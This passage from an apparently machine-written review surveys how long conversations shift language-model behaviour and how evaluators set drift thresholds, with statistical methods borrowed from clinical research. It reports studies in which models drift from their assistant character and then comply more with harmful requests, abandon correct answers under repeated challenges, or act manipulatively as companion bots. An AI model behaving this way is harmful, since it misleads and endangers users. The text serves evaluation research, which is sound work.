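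The divergence between two models can also stay bounded while both drift severely, if they change in the same way. The judge's ratings are better evidence because they compare each reply with the original goal. These ratings were stable or improved slightly during the customer service conversations, which suggests that the simulated customers did not steadily drift away from their goals.

### The same question after 5 and 50 turns

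Asking the same questions after histories of different lengths tests for accumulation more directly. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, did this with twelve models that judged whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. The models judged each of 63 test items in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each combination ten times at a temperature of 1.0.

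Earlier judgments in the conversation changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons with a fresh conversation. The average shift was about five percentage points, and the fitted trend would add less than 0.2 points between the fifth and fiftieth turns. This suggests that drift levels off in repeated yes-or-no judgments. No tests used one to four earlier judgments, so the shift could have been a single jump or a quick rise over the first few turns.

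Temkit found two exceptions. The shift grew slightly with length after evenly split histories (p = .004). In a separate test on code, Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to answer "yes" between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 percentage points after mostly negative histories and 13 after mostly positive ones.

The direction of the main effect is unclear. According to the paper, history makes models more likely to answer "no", especially when that history is negative. But its formula subtracts the share of "no" answers in fresh conversations from the share after a negative history, so the reported value of −0.113 means that "no" became less common. In the separate test on code, "yes" also became more likely after both kinds of history. The finding that the effect does not grow with conversation length holds for either sign, but the sign affects whether the explanation is that models copy their earlier verdicts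 or that they become more lenient in any conversation.

For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected much longer conversations from real work: 57 sessions with AI coding agents, including one in which the agent took 9,643 steps. They saved copies of the context at several points and put 25 probe questions to each copy, then discarded the answers so that they couldn't affect the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant style.

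A control condition replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. In the longest session, ratings were lower after the real history than after the filler at all twelve measurement points, by 0.72 on average. The gap was already present at the first point and did not grow steadily. Compaction (summarising the older text) did not reliably remove it. On five probes about coding, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30, though it appeared at different points in different models.

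Drift also appears to level off early here, but the saved contexts may not have grown much. The paper gives their length as about 30,000 characters, roughly three per step of the longest session. If they were all about that long, the later copies contained different text from the earlier ones but not more of it. Histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the kind of material in the context seems to matter more than what happened in a particular session. A preference for Python is harmless, and the ratings do not show whether the models became less safe.

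Ding and colleagues reversed the change by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected style. Placebo exchanges suggested that the effect was partly a general reset of style. The reminders in the equilibrium study may have worked for the same reason.

### Topics that move a model from its default character

Measurements of activations inside models suggest that the topic of a conversation affects drift more than its length does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and again as itself. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for its normal answers. This gave a direction in the model's activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.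 A high score along it means that the model is close to its default character as a helpful assistant.

Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. The tested models stayed near their default character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

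A separate experiment found some connection between this movement and compliance with harmful requests. The first message gave the model a character to play, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default character, the more often the model complied with the second message (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Compliance also depended on which character the model played. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon was more likely to comply.

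Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a reply's position on the axis from an embedding of the user's latest message. The embedding explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They concluded that the latest message matters more than the previous reply's position, which would count against accumulation.

The two percentages don't establish this, because neither calculation included the model's previous position. Suppose the latest message completely determined the model's position, and successive positions had a correlation of 0.8 because people tend to stay on one subject. The latest message would then explain only (1 − 0.8)/2 = 10% of the variance in the change in position, by the same formula as for the equilibrium regression. A model that kept part of its earlier position could also produce a low figure.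 Adding the previous position to the regression would show how much that position contributes.

Even if only the latest message affects the model's behaviour, that behaviour can deteriorate during a conversation because users write in response to the model. As a user becomes more distressed, each message may move the model a little further from its default character. The axis scores alone do not show whether the model would answer a fixed probe question differently.

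In one conversation, the drift reversed. The first message assigned Qwen an unethical role, and its replies began far from the default character. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the replies returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns. This is a single case, but it shows that a long conversation does not necessarily make a model less safe.

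These results suggest that drift reaches a level that depends on the topic. They apply to mid-sized models without reasoning, in conversations with simulated users. The averages for late turns are less certain than those for early ones because they include only the conversations that lasted that long, which could be as few as ten.

### Models talking to each other

In physics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. Anthropic reported an example in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, most conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words.

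Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how the models talked. In debates between two copies of the same model, replies started close to those from other models' debates, then moved towards different regions depending on the model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did conversations in which neither copy had to defend a side.

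To measure how separate these regions were, they divided the average squared distance from one model's final replies to those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. They take values above 1 as evidence of separation, and all the models exceeded 1. But the ratio always does. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres:

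S = (W_A + W_B + distance²) / W_A

Two models with identically distributed final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The evidence for separate regions therefore has to come from the plotted paths and the repeated runs.

If the models had stopped drifting, the changes from one turn to the next would have shrunk to the noise floor before the twentieth turn. Different final positions do not show this, but the stance measurements provide some evidence of it. When Ko and Geiping asked models without an assigned side to rate their own views after every turn, the ratings stabilised at different levels.

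Results varied more in debates between different models. The two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself, but the figure ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners more than they influenced it, while GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest to influence. Several models softened the position they had to defend, and GPT sometimes reversed it, while Grok kept to its position.

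These results support the view that drift levels off when a model talks to itself, but they do not support a single pattern for conversations between different models. They also matter for drift tests that use a language model as the user, because the simulated user may shift the tested model's style towards its own. The same model could therefore appear stable with one simulator and drift with another.

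### Estimating accuracy in the long run

An average can settle even though individual answers keep changing. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked multiple-choice questions and then challenged the model in nine further turns with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They treated the answers as a Markov chain, which is a process whose next state depends only on its current one. If p is the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn and q is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, the accuracy a changes as follows:

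aₜ₊₁ = (1 − p)aₜ + q(1 − aₜ)

Accuracy stops changing when the two kinds of switch balance, at:

Long-run accuracy = q / (p + q)

If a correct answer becomes wrong with probability p = 0.20 at each turn, and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability q = 0.10, long-run accuracy is 33%. A model that starts at 40% falls to 38.0%, then 36.6%, and the gap to 33% shrinks by 30% at every turn. Even after average accuracy levels off, about 13% of the answers still change at each turn, half from correct to wrong and half from wrong to correct.

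On the MathQA mathematics questions, estimated long-run accuracy averaged 12 percentage points below first-turn accuracy for Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 7 points below for GPT-4.1-nano. The challenges seem to have caused most of the decline. When the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without a challenge, its accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

The Markov chain can't test whether drift accumulates, because constant switching probabilities always lead to a steady level. Its long-run estimates can also fall far outside the observed range. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy began at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but its estimated long-run accuracy was 25.8%. One possible reason is that the chain applies the same switching probability to every correct answer, although a model may be more likely to change some answers than others.

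The formula also explains how accuracy can rise under pressure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly two points. He et al. suggest that random switching caused the gain. If a model guessed again at random among five options at every turn, its accuracy would move towards 20% without the model learning anything. The fitted chains describe the observed accuracy fairly well, so the results are compatible with accuracy levelling off in older models that face repeated challenges. The study has no error bars.

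### Evidence for accumulation and sudden jumps

Some short experiments find a continuing change. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) scored replies on whether they supported users' autonomy or encouraged dependence on the model. Between the first and tenth turns, all five models moved towards closed questions, and the risk scores tended to rise even as users demanded less. Llama changed little overall. Qwen and Gemini both became more directive, though Gemini gave more recommendations and Qwen fewer.

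This is evidence that drift accumulates gradually in some models over ten turns. However, the published curves cover the five features with the clearest trends, so they probably make the drift look more consistent than it was. Ten turns are also too few to show whether the change would have continued.

The strongest claim that drift accumulates comes from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (2026), in which a stability score for groups of agents fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points per 50 after 300 interactions. The paper attributes this acceleration to feedback loops. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence that real agents behave this way.

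Whether drift accumulates or levels off can also depend on the task. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) examined what happens when someone keeps asking a model to improve its work without saying how. The output first improved, then drifted, and finally reached a stable but unproductive state. Ideas became repetitive, and on mathematics problems the models confidently defended faulty reasoning, but code became increasingly complex. Drift might therefore appear to level off if an evaluator measures the variety of ideas, but to accumulate if they measure the length of the code.

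*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) presents a theory of why a model's output can suddenly turn from good to bad. In this theory, the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next, weighs the conversation so far against possible good and bad outputs. The balance can shift gradually while the output remains good, until the bad output becomes the stronger candidate and the model switches to it. The paper derives a formula for the number of good outputs before the switch and tests it on 18 combinations of model and prompt. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two that were too close to call.

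A gradual internal change can therefore produce an abrupt change in behaviour, especially at temperature zero. An evaluator who scores only the text would see no drift until the behaviour changed. Sampling many replies per turn at a temperature above zero could reveal the bad output becoming more common before then.

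## Setting a tolerance threshold

A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot needs a tolerance threshold, ε, to judge whether drift is acceptable if it levels off at a displacement of, for example, 0.05 or 0.40. Jamshidi and colleagues advise evaluators to choose ε relative to the observed scale of the risk scores. This advice can be interpreted in at least four ways, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

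### Four meanings of "the observed scale"

Take the earlier example of four independent scores from 0 to 1, each with a repeat standard deviation of 0.05:

| Basis for ε | Example of a rule | Value of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the full range | 10% of one score's range | 0.10 |
| Multiple of repeat variation | Three repeat standard deviations | 0.15 |
| Percentile of ordinary step changes | 95th percentile in conversations without pressure | 0.22 |
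| Smallest change that matters in use | Judgment of experts or users | Depends on the use |

Setting the threshold as a share of the score's range requires no data and gives every model the same limit. But many risk scores use only a small part of their range. A hostile language score could triple from 0.03 to 0.09, and the change would still be below a limit of 0.10. The rule is also ambiguous for distances. The largest possible distance between two profiles of four scores is 2, so "10% of the range" could mean either 0.10 or 0.20.

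A limit of three repeat standard deviations is less strict than it sounds. Without drift, the difference between two replies on a single score exceeds it 3.4% of the time, and the distance between them over four scores exceeds it 34% of the time.

With the percentile rule, the evaluator runs conversations that contain no pressure and sets the limit at the 95th percentile of their step changes. This works even if the scores are not normally distributed, but it needs a lot of data. In the example, an estimate from 100 independent steps could fall anywhere between about 0.20 and 0.26 by chance. The conversations must also resemble the test in length and subject, because a conversation that jumps between topics has larger step changes and would loosen the limit. Taking the percentile from the pressured conversations would be useless, because 5% of their steps would exceed it however badly the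 model behaves.

Psychotherapy researchers have faced a similar choice when looking for sudden improvements between one session and the next. According to *suddengains*, a paper on software for this purpose, Tang and DeRubeis first chose a cut-off of 7 points on the Beck Depression Inventory questionnaire by looking at the distribution of changes between sessions. Later researchers noticed that 7 points was close to the value from a formula based on measurement error, and most have since used that formula for other questionnaires.

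The scores alone can't determine the smallest change that matters. An employer might decide, for example, that the share of misleading HR notes must not rise by more than two percentage points, which sets ε at 0.02 for that risk.

### The same change under different rules

The persona experiments show how much depends on the rule. The ADHD ratings ran from 0 to 36, and the eating-disorder scores from 0 to 6:

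| Change within conversations | Share of the range | Repeat standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD, average of all models: −3.5 | 10% | 1.3 or 2.1 |
| ADHD, Claude Sonnet 4.5: −1.6 | 4.4% | 0.6 |
| ADHD, GPT-5.1: −5.5 | 15% | 3.4 |
| Eating disorders, Claude Sonnet 4.6: +0.21 | 3.5% | 1.3 |

The last column gives two values for the average fall of 3.5 points because the models differ in how much they vary. The fall equals 1.3 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.1.

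If an evaluator sets ε at 4% of the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails the ADHD test and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes the eating-disorder test. If ε is instead one repeat standard deviation, both results reverse. More data would not settle the disagreement, because all these changes are averages over many conversations and most are far larger than their standard errors.

### False alarms and missed drift

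An evaluator can check a proposed threshold by applying it to cases with a known answer. In the noise-only case from the earlier discussion of distances, the model does not drift. In the slow-drift case, one of its four scores rises by 0.02 per turn, for a true displacement of 0.18 by the tenth turn. The table shows how often the measured change exceeds each threshold:

| ε | Any single step, no drift | Any single step, slow drift | Displacement at turn 10, no drift | Displacement at turn 10, slow drift |
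|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 34% | 35% | 34% | 86% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 49% |

As before, displacement separates the two models far better than single steps do, but choosing a threshold still means trading missed drift against false alarms. A threshold of 0.10 catches nearly all the drift but raises a false alarm in three-quarters of the conversations without drift. A threshold of 0.22 raises few false alarms but misses half of the drift.

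The stress test's rule compares the average step change with the threshold. That average is 0.133 for the model without drift and 0.134 for the model with it, so both fail at 0.10 and pass at 0.15 and 0.22. Only a threshold between 0.133 and 0.134 would pass the first model and fail the second, and nobody could estimate the average accurately enough to use it.

### Reliable change and detectable change

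Clinical researchers have formulas for deciding whether a difference between two scores is larger than measurement error. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used one to classify individual therapy clients, because a difference between group averages does not show how many people improved. Their reliable change index is:

S_E = s × √(1 − r)

S_diff = √(2 × S_E²)

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff

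x₁ and x₂ are a person's scores before and after therapy, s is the standard deviation across people, and r is the test-retest reliability. S_E is the standard error of measurement, the typical error in one score, and S_diff is the typical error in the difference between two scores. If nothing has changed, the index falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

In their worked example, a client scores 32.5 before therapy and 47.5 afterwards, on a scale where higher is better. With s = 7.5 and r = 0.80, S_E is 3.35 and S_diff is 4.74. The index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so the change is reliable.

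The client may still not have recovered. In the same example, people in therapy average 40 and people who function well average 60. Jacobson and Truax describe three cut-offs for recovery, which here are 45 (two standard deviations below the higher average), 50 (halfway between the averages) and 55 (two standard deviations above the lower average). A client at 47.5 has recovered by the first cut-off but not by the other two.

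For a language model, repeated-input testing estimates S_E directly, because S_E is the standard deviation of scores across repeats. If this is 0.06 for one-sidedness in the workplace dispute, S_diff is 0.085. The rise of 0.60 by the third turn then has an index of 7.1, which chance can't plausibly explain. The remaining rise of 0.10 at the fifth turn has an index of only 1.2. This calculation assumes that scores vary equally at both turns being compared, which an evaluator should check.

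De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give the same formula in a form that leads directly to a threshold:

Minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × S_E

When two single replies are compared, the minimal detectable change is 9.3 points for the therapy example and 0.17 for one-sidedness. If the evaluator averages k replies at each turn, it shrinks by a factor of √k, so three replies per turn would reduce 0.17 to just under 0.10.

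### Changes that matter

The smallest change a measure can detect may be larger or smaller than the smallest change that matters. De Vet and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse the two. One popular rule, for example, treats half a standard deviation as the smallest important change. De Vet and colleagues point out that half a standard deviation equals one standard error of measurement when the reliability is 0.75, and that the rule has more to do with what people can notice than with what they care about. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, a review of the terminology, found that similar terms still refer to different concepts.

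De Vet and colleagues prefer to find an important change by comparing the scores with an outside judgment, which they call an anchor. The anchor is usually the patients' own account of how much better or worse they feel. One method is to average the change in score among patients who report a small but important change. Another is to try many cut-offs and pick the one with the fewest missed changes and false alarms combined.

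An evaluator could adapt the second method by showing experts an early and a late reply to the same probe question and asking whether the later one is worse in a way that matters. Suppose a limit of 0.15 misses 10% of the important changes and wrongly flags 30% of the other pairs, while a limit of 0.25 misses 20% and wrongly flags 8%. Using this method, the evaluator would choose 0.25 because its error rates add up to 28%, compared with 40% for 0.15. A safety team might still prefer 0.15 if it considers a missed failure worse than an unnecessary investigation.

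The smallest important change depends heavily on the anchor's wording. In studies of back, neck and leg problems that required a fairly large improvement, it was 2.3 to 2.6 times the standard error of measurement. In studies of heart and lung disease that accepted a slight improvement, it was about one standard error. It can also depend on the starting score and the direction of change, so a single ε for all risks and starting points is hard to defend. Anchors also require experts who agree with one another, and the clinicians who rated single turns for DistressBench did not agree.

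When the two thresholds differ, a result can pass one and fail the other. *Score interpretation thresholds*, a study of a questionnaire for people with thyroid cancer, recommends treating a change that is important but not detectable as suggestive, not confirmed. Single-question scores on that questionnaire have only four levels, so the smallest change a patient can register is 33 points out of 100. A judge model that rates replies from 0 to 3 has the same problem. If ε is 10% of the range, a one-level difference between two single ratings would count as instability. Averaging many ratings makes smaller changes visible.

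### When an erratic model gets a wider tolerance

Basing ε on a model's own variation is circular, because a more erratic model gets a more generous limit. Suppose model A has a repeat standard deviation of 0.02 and model B has one of 0.10, and the average one-sidedness of both models' advice rises by 0.20 over ten turns. If the limit is three repeat standard deviations, A fails because its limit is 0.06, and B passes because its limit is 0.30. A developer could also help a model pass by making its replies more random.

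Jacobson and Truax noticed a similar problem in therapy research. If researchers calculate the cut-off for recovery from each study's own clients, the cut-offs differ and the results aren't comparable. The cut-off is also easier to reach in a study with more severely affected clients. Jacobson and Truax recommend combining the samples from many studies to set a single cut-off for all of them.

Evaluators of drift can likewise use separate data to fix the scale before the test, then apply it to every model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn did this in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), for a chat interface that displays six traits of a model, such as empathy and toxicity, calculated from its activations. Before the study, they simulated conversations under instructions designed to make each trait as strong or as weak as possible, with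 the user's messages in ten random orders, and used the highest and lowest values as the ends of the scale. This keeps the scale independent of the model's behaviour in the later test, but makes it depend on the most extreme simulated replies.

B's developer could fairly object that B will often exceed a fixed ε by chance. Taking more samples from B solves this without widening its tolerance. To estimate the change with a standard error of 0.02, an evaluator needs two replies per turn from A and 50 from B. The evaluator can then apply the same limit to both models with the same precision. The evaluator should report B's high repeat variance separately, perhaps with its own limit, because users may find an erratic model risky even if it never drifts.

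The reference data can still favour some models. An evaluator who sees the results first could choose the data, or the value of ε, that gives the verdict they want. Singh and colleagues avoided this in CoMPASS by setting their limit for a negligible effect in advance.

### Why "no significant drift" does not mean "stable"

A significance test assumes there is no drift and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small experiment will usually give a non-significant result even if the model drifts. If that result counted as stability, collecting less data would make a drifting model more likely to pass.

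Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true change, δ, is at least as large as the tolerance, and declares the model stable only if the data rule that out. In the standard version, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing medicines, the observed difference d must pass two tests:

(d + ε) / SE > 1.645 and (ε − d) / SE > 1.645

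The first test rules out a fall of ε or more, and the second rules out a rise of ε or more. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for δ lies entirely between −ε and ε. Regulators use this method to check that generic medicines deliver nearly the same amount of the drug to the body as the original.

Suppose ε is 0.10 for one-sidedness, the repeat standard deviation is 0.06, and the average score is 0.03 higher at the tenth turn than at the first. The verdicts depend on the number of replies per turn:

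| Replies per turn | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | −0.051 to 0.111 | No significant drift | Stability not shown |
| 20 | 0.019 | −0.001 to 0.061 | No significant drift | Stable |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.020 to 0.040 | Significant drift | Stable |

With three replies, the evaluator has found no significant drift, but the true change could still exceed the tolerance. With 200, the model has certainly drifted, by an amount that the evaluator decided in advance to accept. (The calculation treats the standard deviation as known. With only three replies, an estimated one would make the interval wider still.)

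A stricter tolerance takes more replies to demonstrate. If the model does not drift at all, an evaluator needs about seven replies per turn for an 80% chance of showing stability within 0.10, 25 for 0.05, and 155 for 0.02.

If only deterioration matters, the evaluator can drop the first test and check that the score has not risen by ε or more. This suits safety better than a distance measure, because a model that becomes more careful would not fail. If there are several risks, the evaluator can require the model to pass on each one. This does not increase the chance of wrongly declaring the model stable, but it makes a truly stable model less likely to pass.

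Some results will show neither drift beyond the tolerance nor stability, and a report should say so. Jacobson and Truax did this with 30 couples in marital therapy. They counted 14 couples (47%) as unclassifiable because these couples finished so close to the cut-off for recovery that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. Another 20% had recovered, and 33% were unchanged or worse. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later review of their method, also classifies people as reliably improved, reliably deteriorated or indeterminate.

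### Averages and rare jumps

Like the stress test's rule, an equivalence test on averages can miss rare, severe failures. For example, if the step change is 0.05 in 95 conversations and 1.0 in the other five, the average is 0.0975, just within a tolerance of 0.10. If a sixth conversation had a step change of 1.0 instead of 0.05, the average would be 0.107, which exceeds the tolerance.

A limit on the share of large changes addresses this directly:

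Pr[step change > ε] ≤ α

The evaluator has to choose ε, the size of change that counts as a jump, and α, the largest share of conversations that may contain a jump. Estimating the rate of rare jumps takes a large sample. Five jumps in 100 conversations are compatible with a true rate between 1.6% and 11.3%. If none of the 100 conversations contains a jump, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 conversations without a jump.

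Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, report several such measures for the same conversations. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to stay safe in conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model rated the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation passed if its average was at least 2.8. For the 7B model, the failure rates were:

| Rule for a failed conversation | Before training | After training |
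|---|---|---|
| Average safety below 2.8 | 75.3% | 35.1% |
| At least one unsafe reply | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| Failure at the final turn | 44.3% | 3.4% |

Training helped by every measure, but more than a quarter of the trained model's conversations still contained an unsafe reply. Someone who checked only the final turns would miss most of these conversations, because the model hardly ever failed there.

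Hu and colleagues also repeated their analysis with looser and stricter limits, which is known as a threshold sweep:

| Minimum average safety | Original model | SaFeR-VLM, an earlier method | SaFeR-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 32.7% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| 2.8 | 24.7% | 55.2% | 64.9% |
| 3.0 | 16.1% | 37.6% | 45.2% |

Each percentage is the share of conversations that passed. The models rank in the same order at every limit, which supports the claim that the training works. The pass rates are much less reliable, since the original model's rate halves between the loosest and the strictest limit. Testing a range of limits can therefore justify a ranking without justifying a claim that a model is safe.

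A single bad reply is less likely to breach a fixed limit on the average score in a longer conversation. In a ten-turn conversation, nine perfect scores and one of −1, which the judge's instructions define as mildly harmful, average 2.6. That passes the loosest limit. In a five-turn conversation, the same reply would lower the average to 2.2, which fails every limit.

In a second sweep, they varied the score below which a single reply counted as a failure. The share of conversations that lasted ten turns without a failure was:

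| A reply fails if it scores below | Original model | SaFeR-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

The main analysis uses a limit of 2. But under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal scores 0 and a refusal with no alternative or context scores 1, so both count as safety failures. At a limit of 3, a refusal that lectures the user also fails. Only a limit of 0 restricts failures to harmful replies. The steep fall from 71% to 42% probably reflects how the trained model words its refusals more than how safe it is.

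### Checking at every turn

A threshold that works for one comparison raises more false alarms when the evaluator applies it at every turn. If each of nine steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

The steps in a conversation are not independent, however, because neighbouring steps share a reply. If the fifth reply has an unusually high score, the steps to and from it will both be large. In the noise-only example, the chance that a step exceeds the 95th percentile rises from 5% to about 16% if the previous step did. False alarms therefore cluster, and the chance of at least one false alarm in nine steps is about 34%. Displacements have a similar problem because each one uses the first reply, so an odd first reply can make every later turn look like drift.

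The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and it works whether or not the comparisons are independent. With nine steps, each may have a false-alarm rate of 0.56%, which raises ε from 0.22 to 0.27. The higher limit makes the test less sensitive. At the tenth turn, the displacement exceeds 0.27 in only 22% of the slow-drift conversations, compared with 49% for the original limit of 0.22. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the model has changed by the end can avoid this loss of sensitivity by planning a single comparison between the first and last turns.

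In the workplace dispute, one-sidedness rose by 0.20 between the first and second turns. This gives a reliable change index of 2.4, which is above the usual limit of 1.96. But because the evaluator compares four later turns with the first, the limit has to be corrected to 2.50. Under the corrected limit, the rise at the second turn does not count as reliable, while the rise at the third turn, with an index of 7.1, still does.

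Alternatively, the evaluator can find the largest step change in each ordinary conversation of the same length and set ε to the 95th percentile of those maxima. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% per conversation and automatically accounts for the dependence between steps.

Tests that record whether a model ever fails have a related problem, because every extra turn is another chance to fail. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play friends or romantic partners for simulated users, who tried to provoke harmful behaviour such as manipulation. They ran the same 1,300 settings separately at four conversation lengths, and a judge model labelled each conversation as a whole safe or unsafe. On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe with one turn, 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven.

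A limit on the unsafe rate is therefore meaningless without a conversation length. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest of the ten models, would meet a 5% limit in three-turn conversations (3.5%) but narrowly exceed it in five-turn ones (5.1%).

The rising rate does not show that the models became less safe as conversations went on. Liao and colleagues report that 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations first became unsafe at the first turn, which is about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations. A constant 4.6% risk at every turn would make 28% of them unsafe by the seventh, almost exactly the observed rate. The timing of the first failures suggests that the risk varied somewhat, from about 6% per turn at the second and third turns to about 3% at the sixth and seventh among conversations that were still safe, although the most vulnerable conversations had already failed by then.

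The one-turn test is also a poor baseline for the longer tests. Its unsafe rate of 9.8% is twice the first-turn rate in the seven-turn conversations, possibly because the simulated user had to apply all the pressure in one message.

The interface that Karny and colleagues built sets no minimum size for the changes it announces. After each user message, it finds the trait that has changed most since the previous turn and announces a "Behavioral Swing" in the chat. One trait always changes most, so users see an announcement even when all six have barely changed. This is reasonable for an interface meant to direct attention, but users may take every announcement as a warning.

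In a trial with 246 people, those who saw the complete interface judged the chatbot's traits more accurately than those who saw a fixed chart. Karny and colleagues did not test the announcements separately, so the trial does not show whether requiring a minimum size of change would have helped. Their simulations could suggest a minimum, since messages written to shift a particular trait changed its score by 0.01 to 0.69, and a change near 0.01 is hardly worth announcing.
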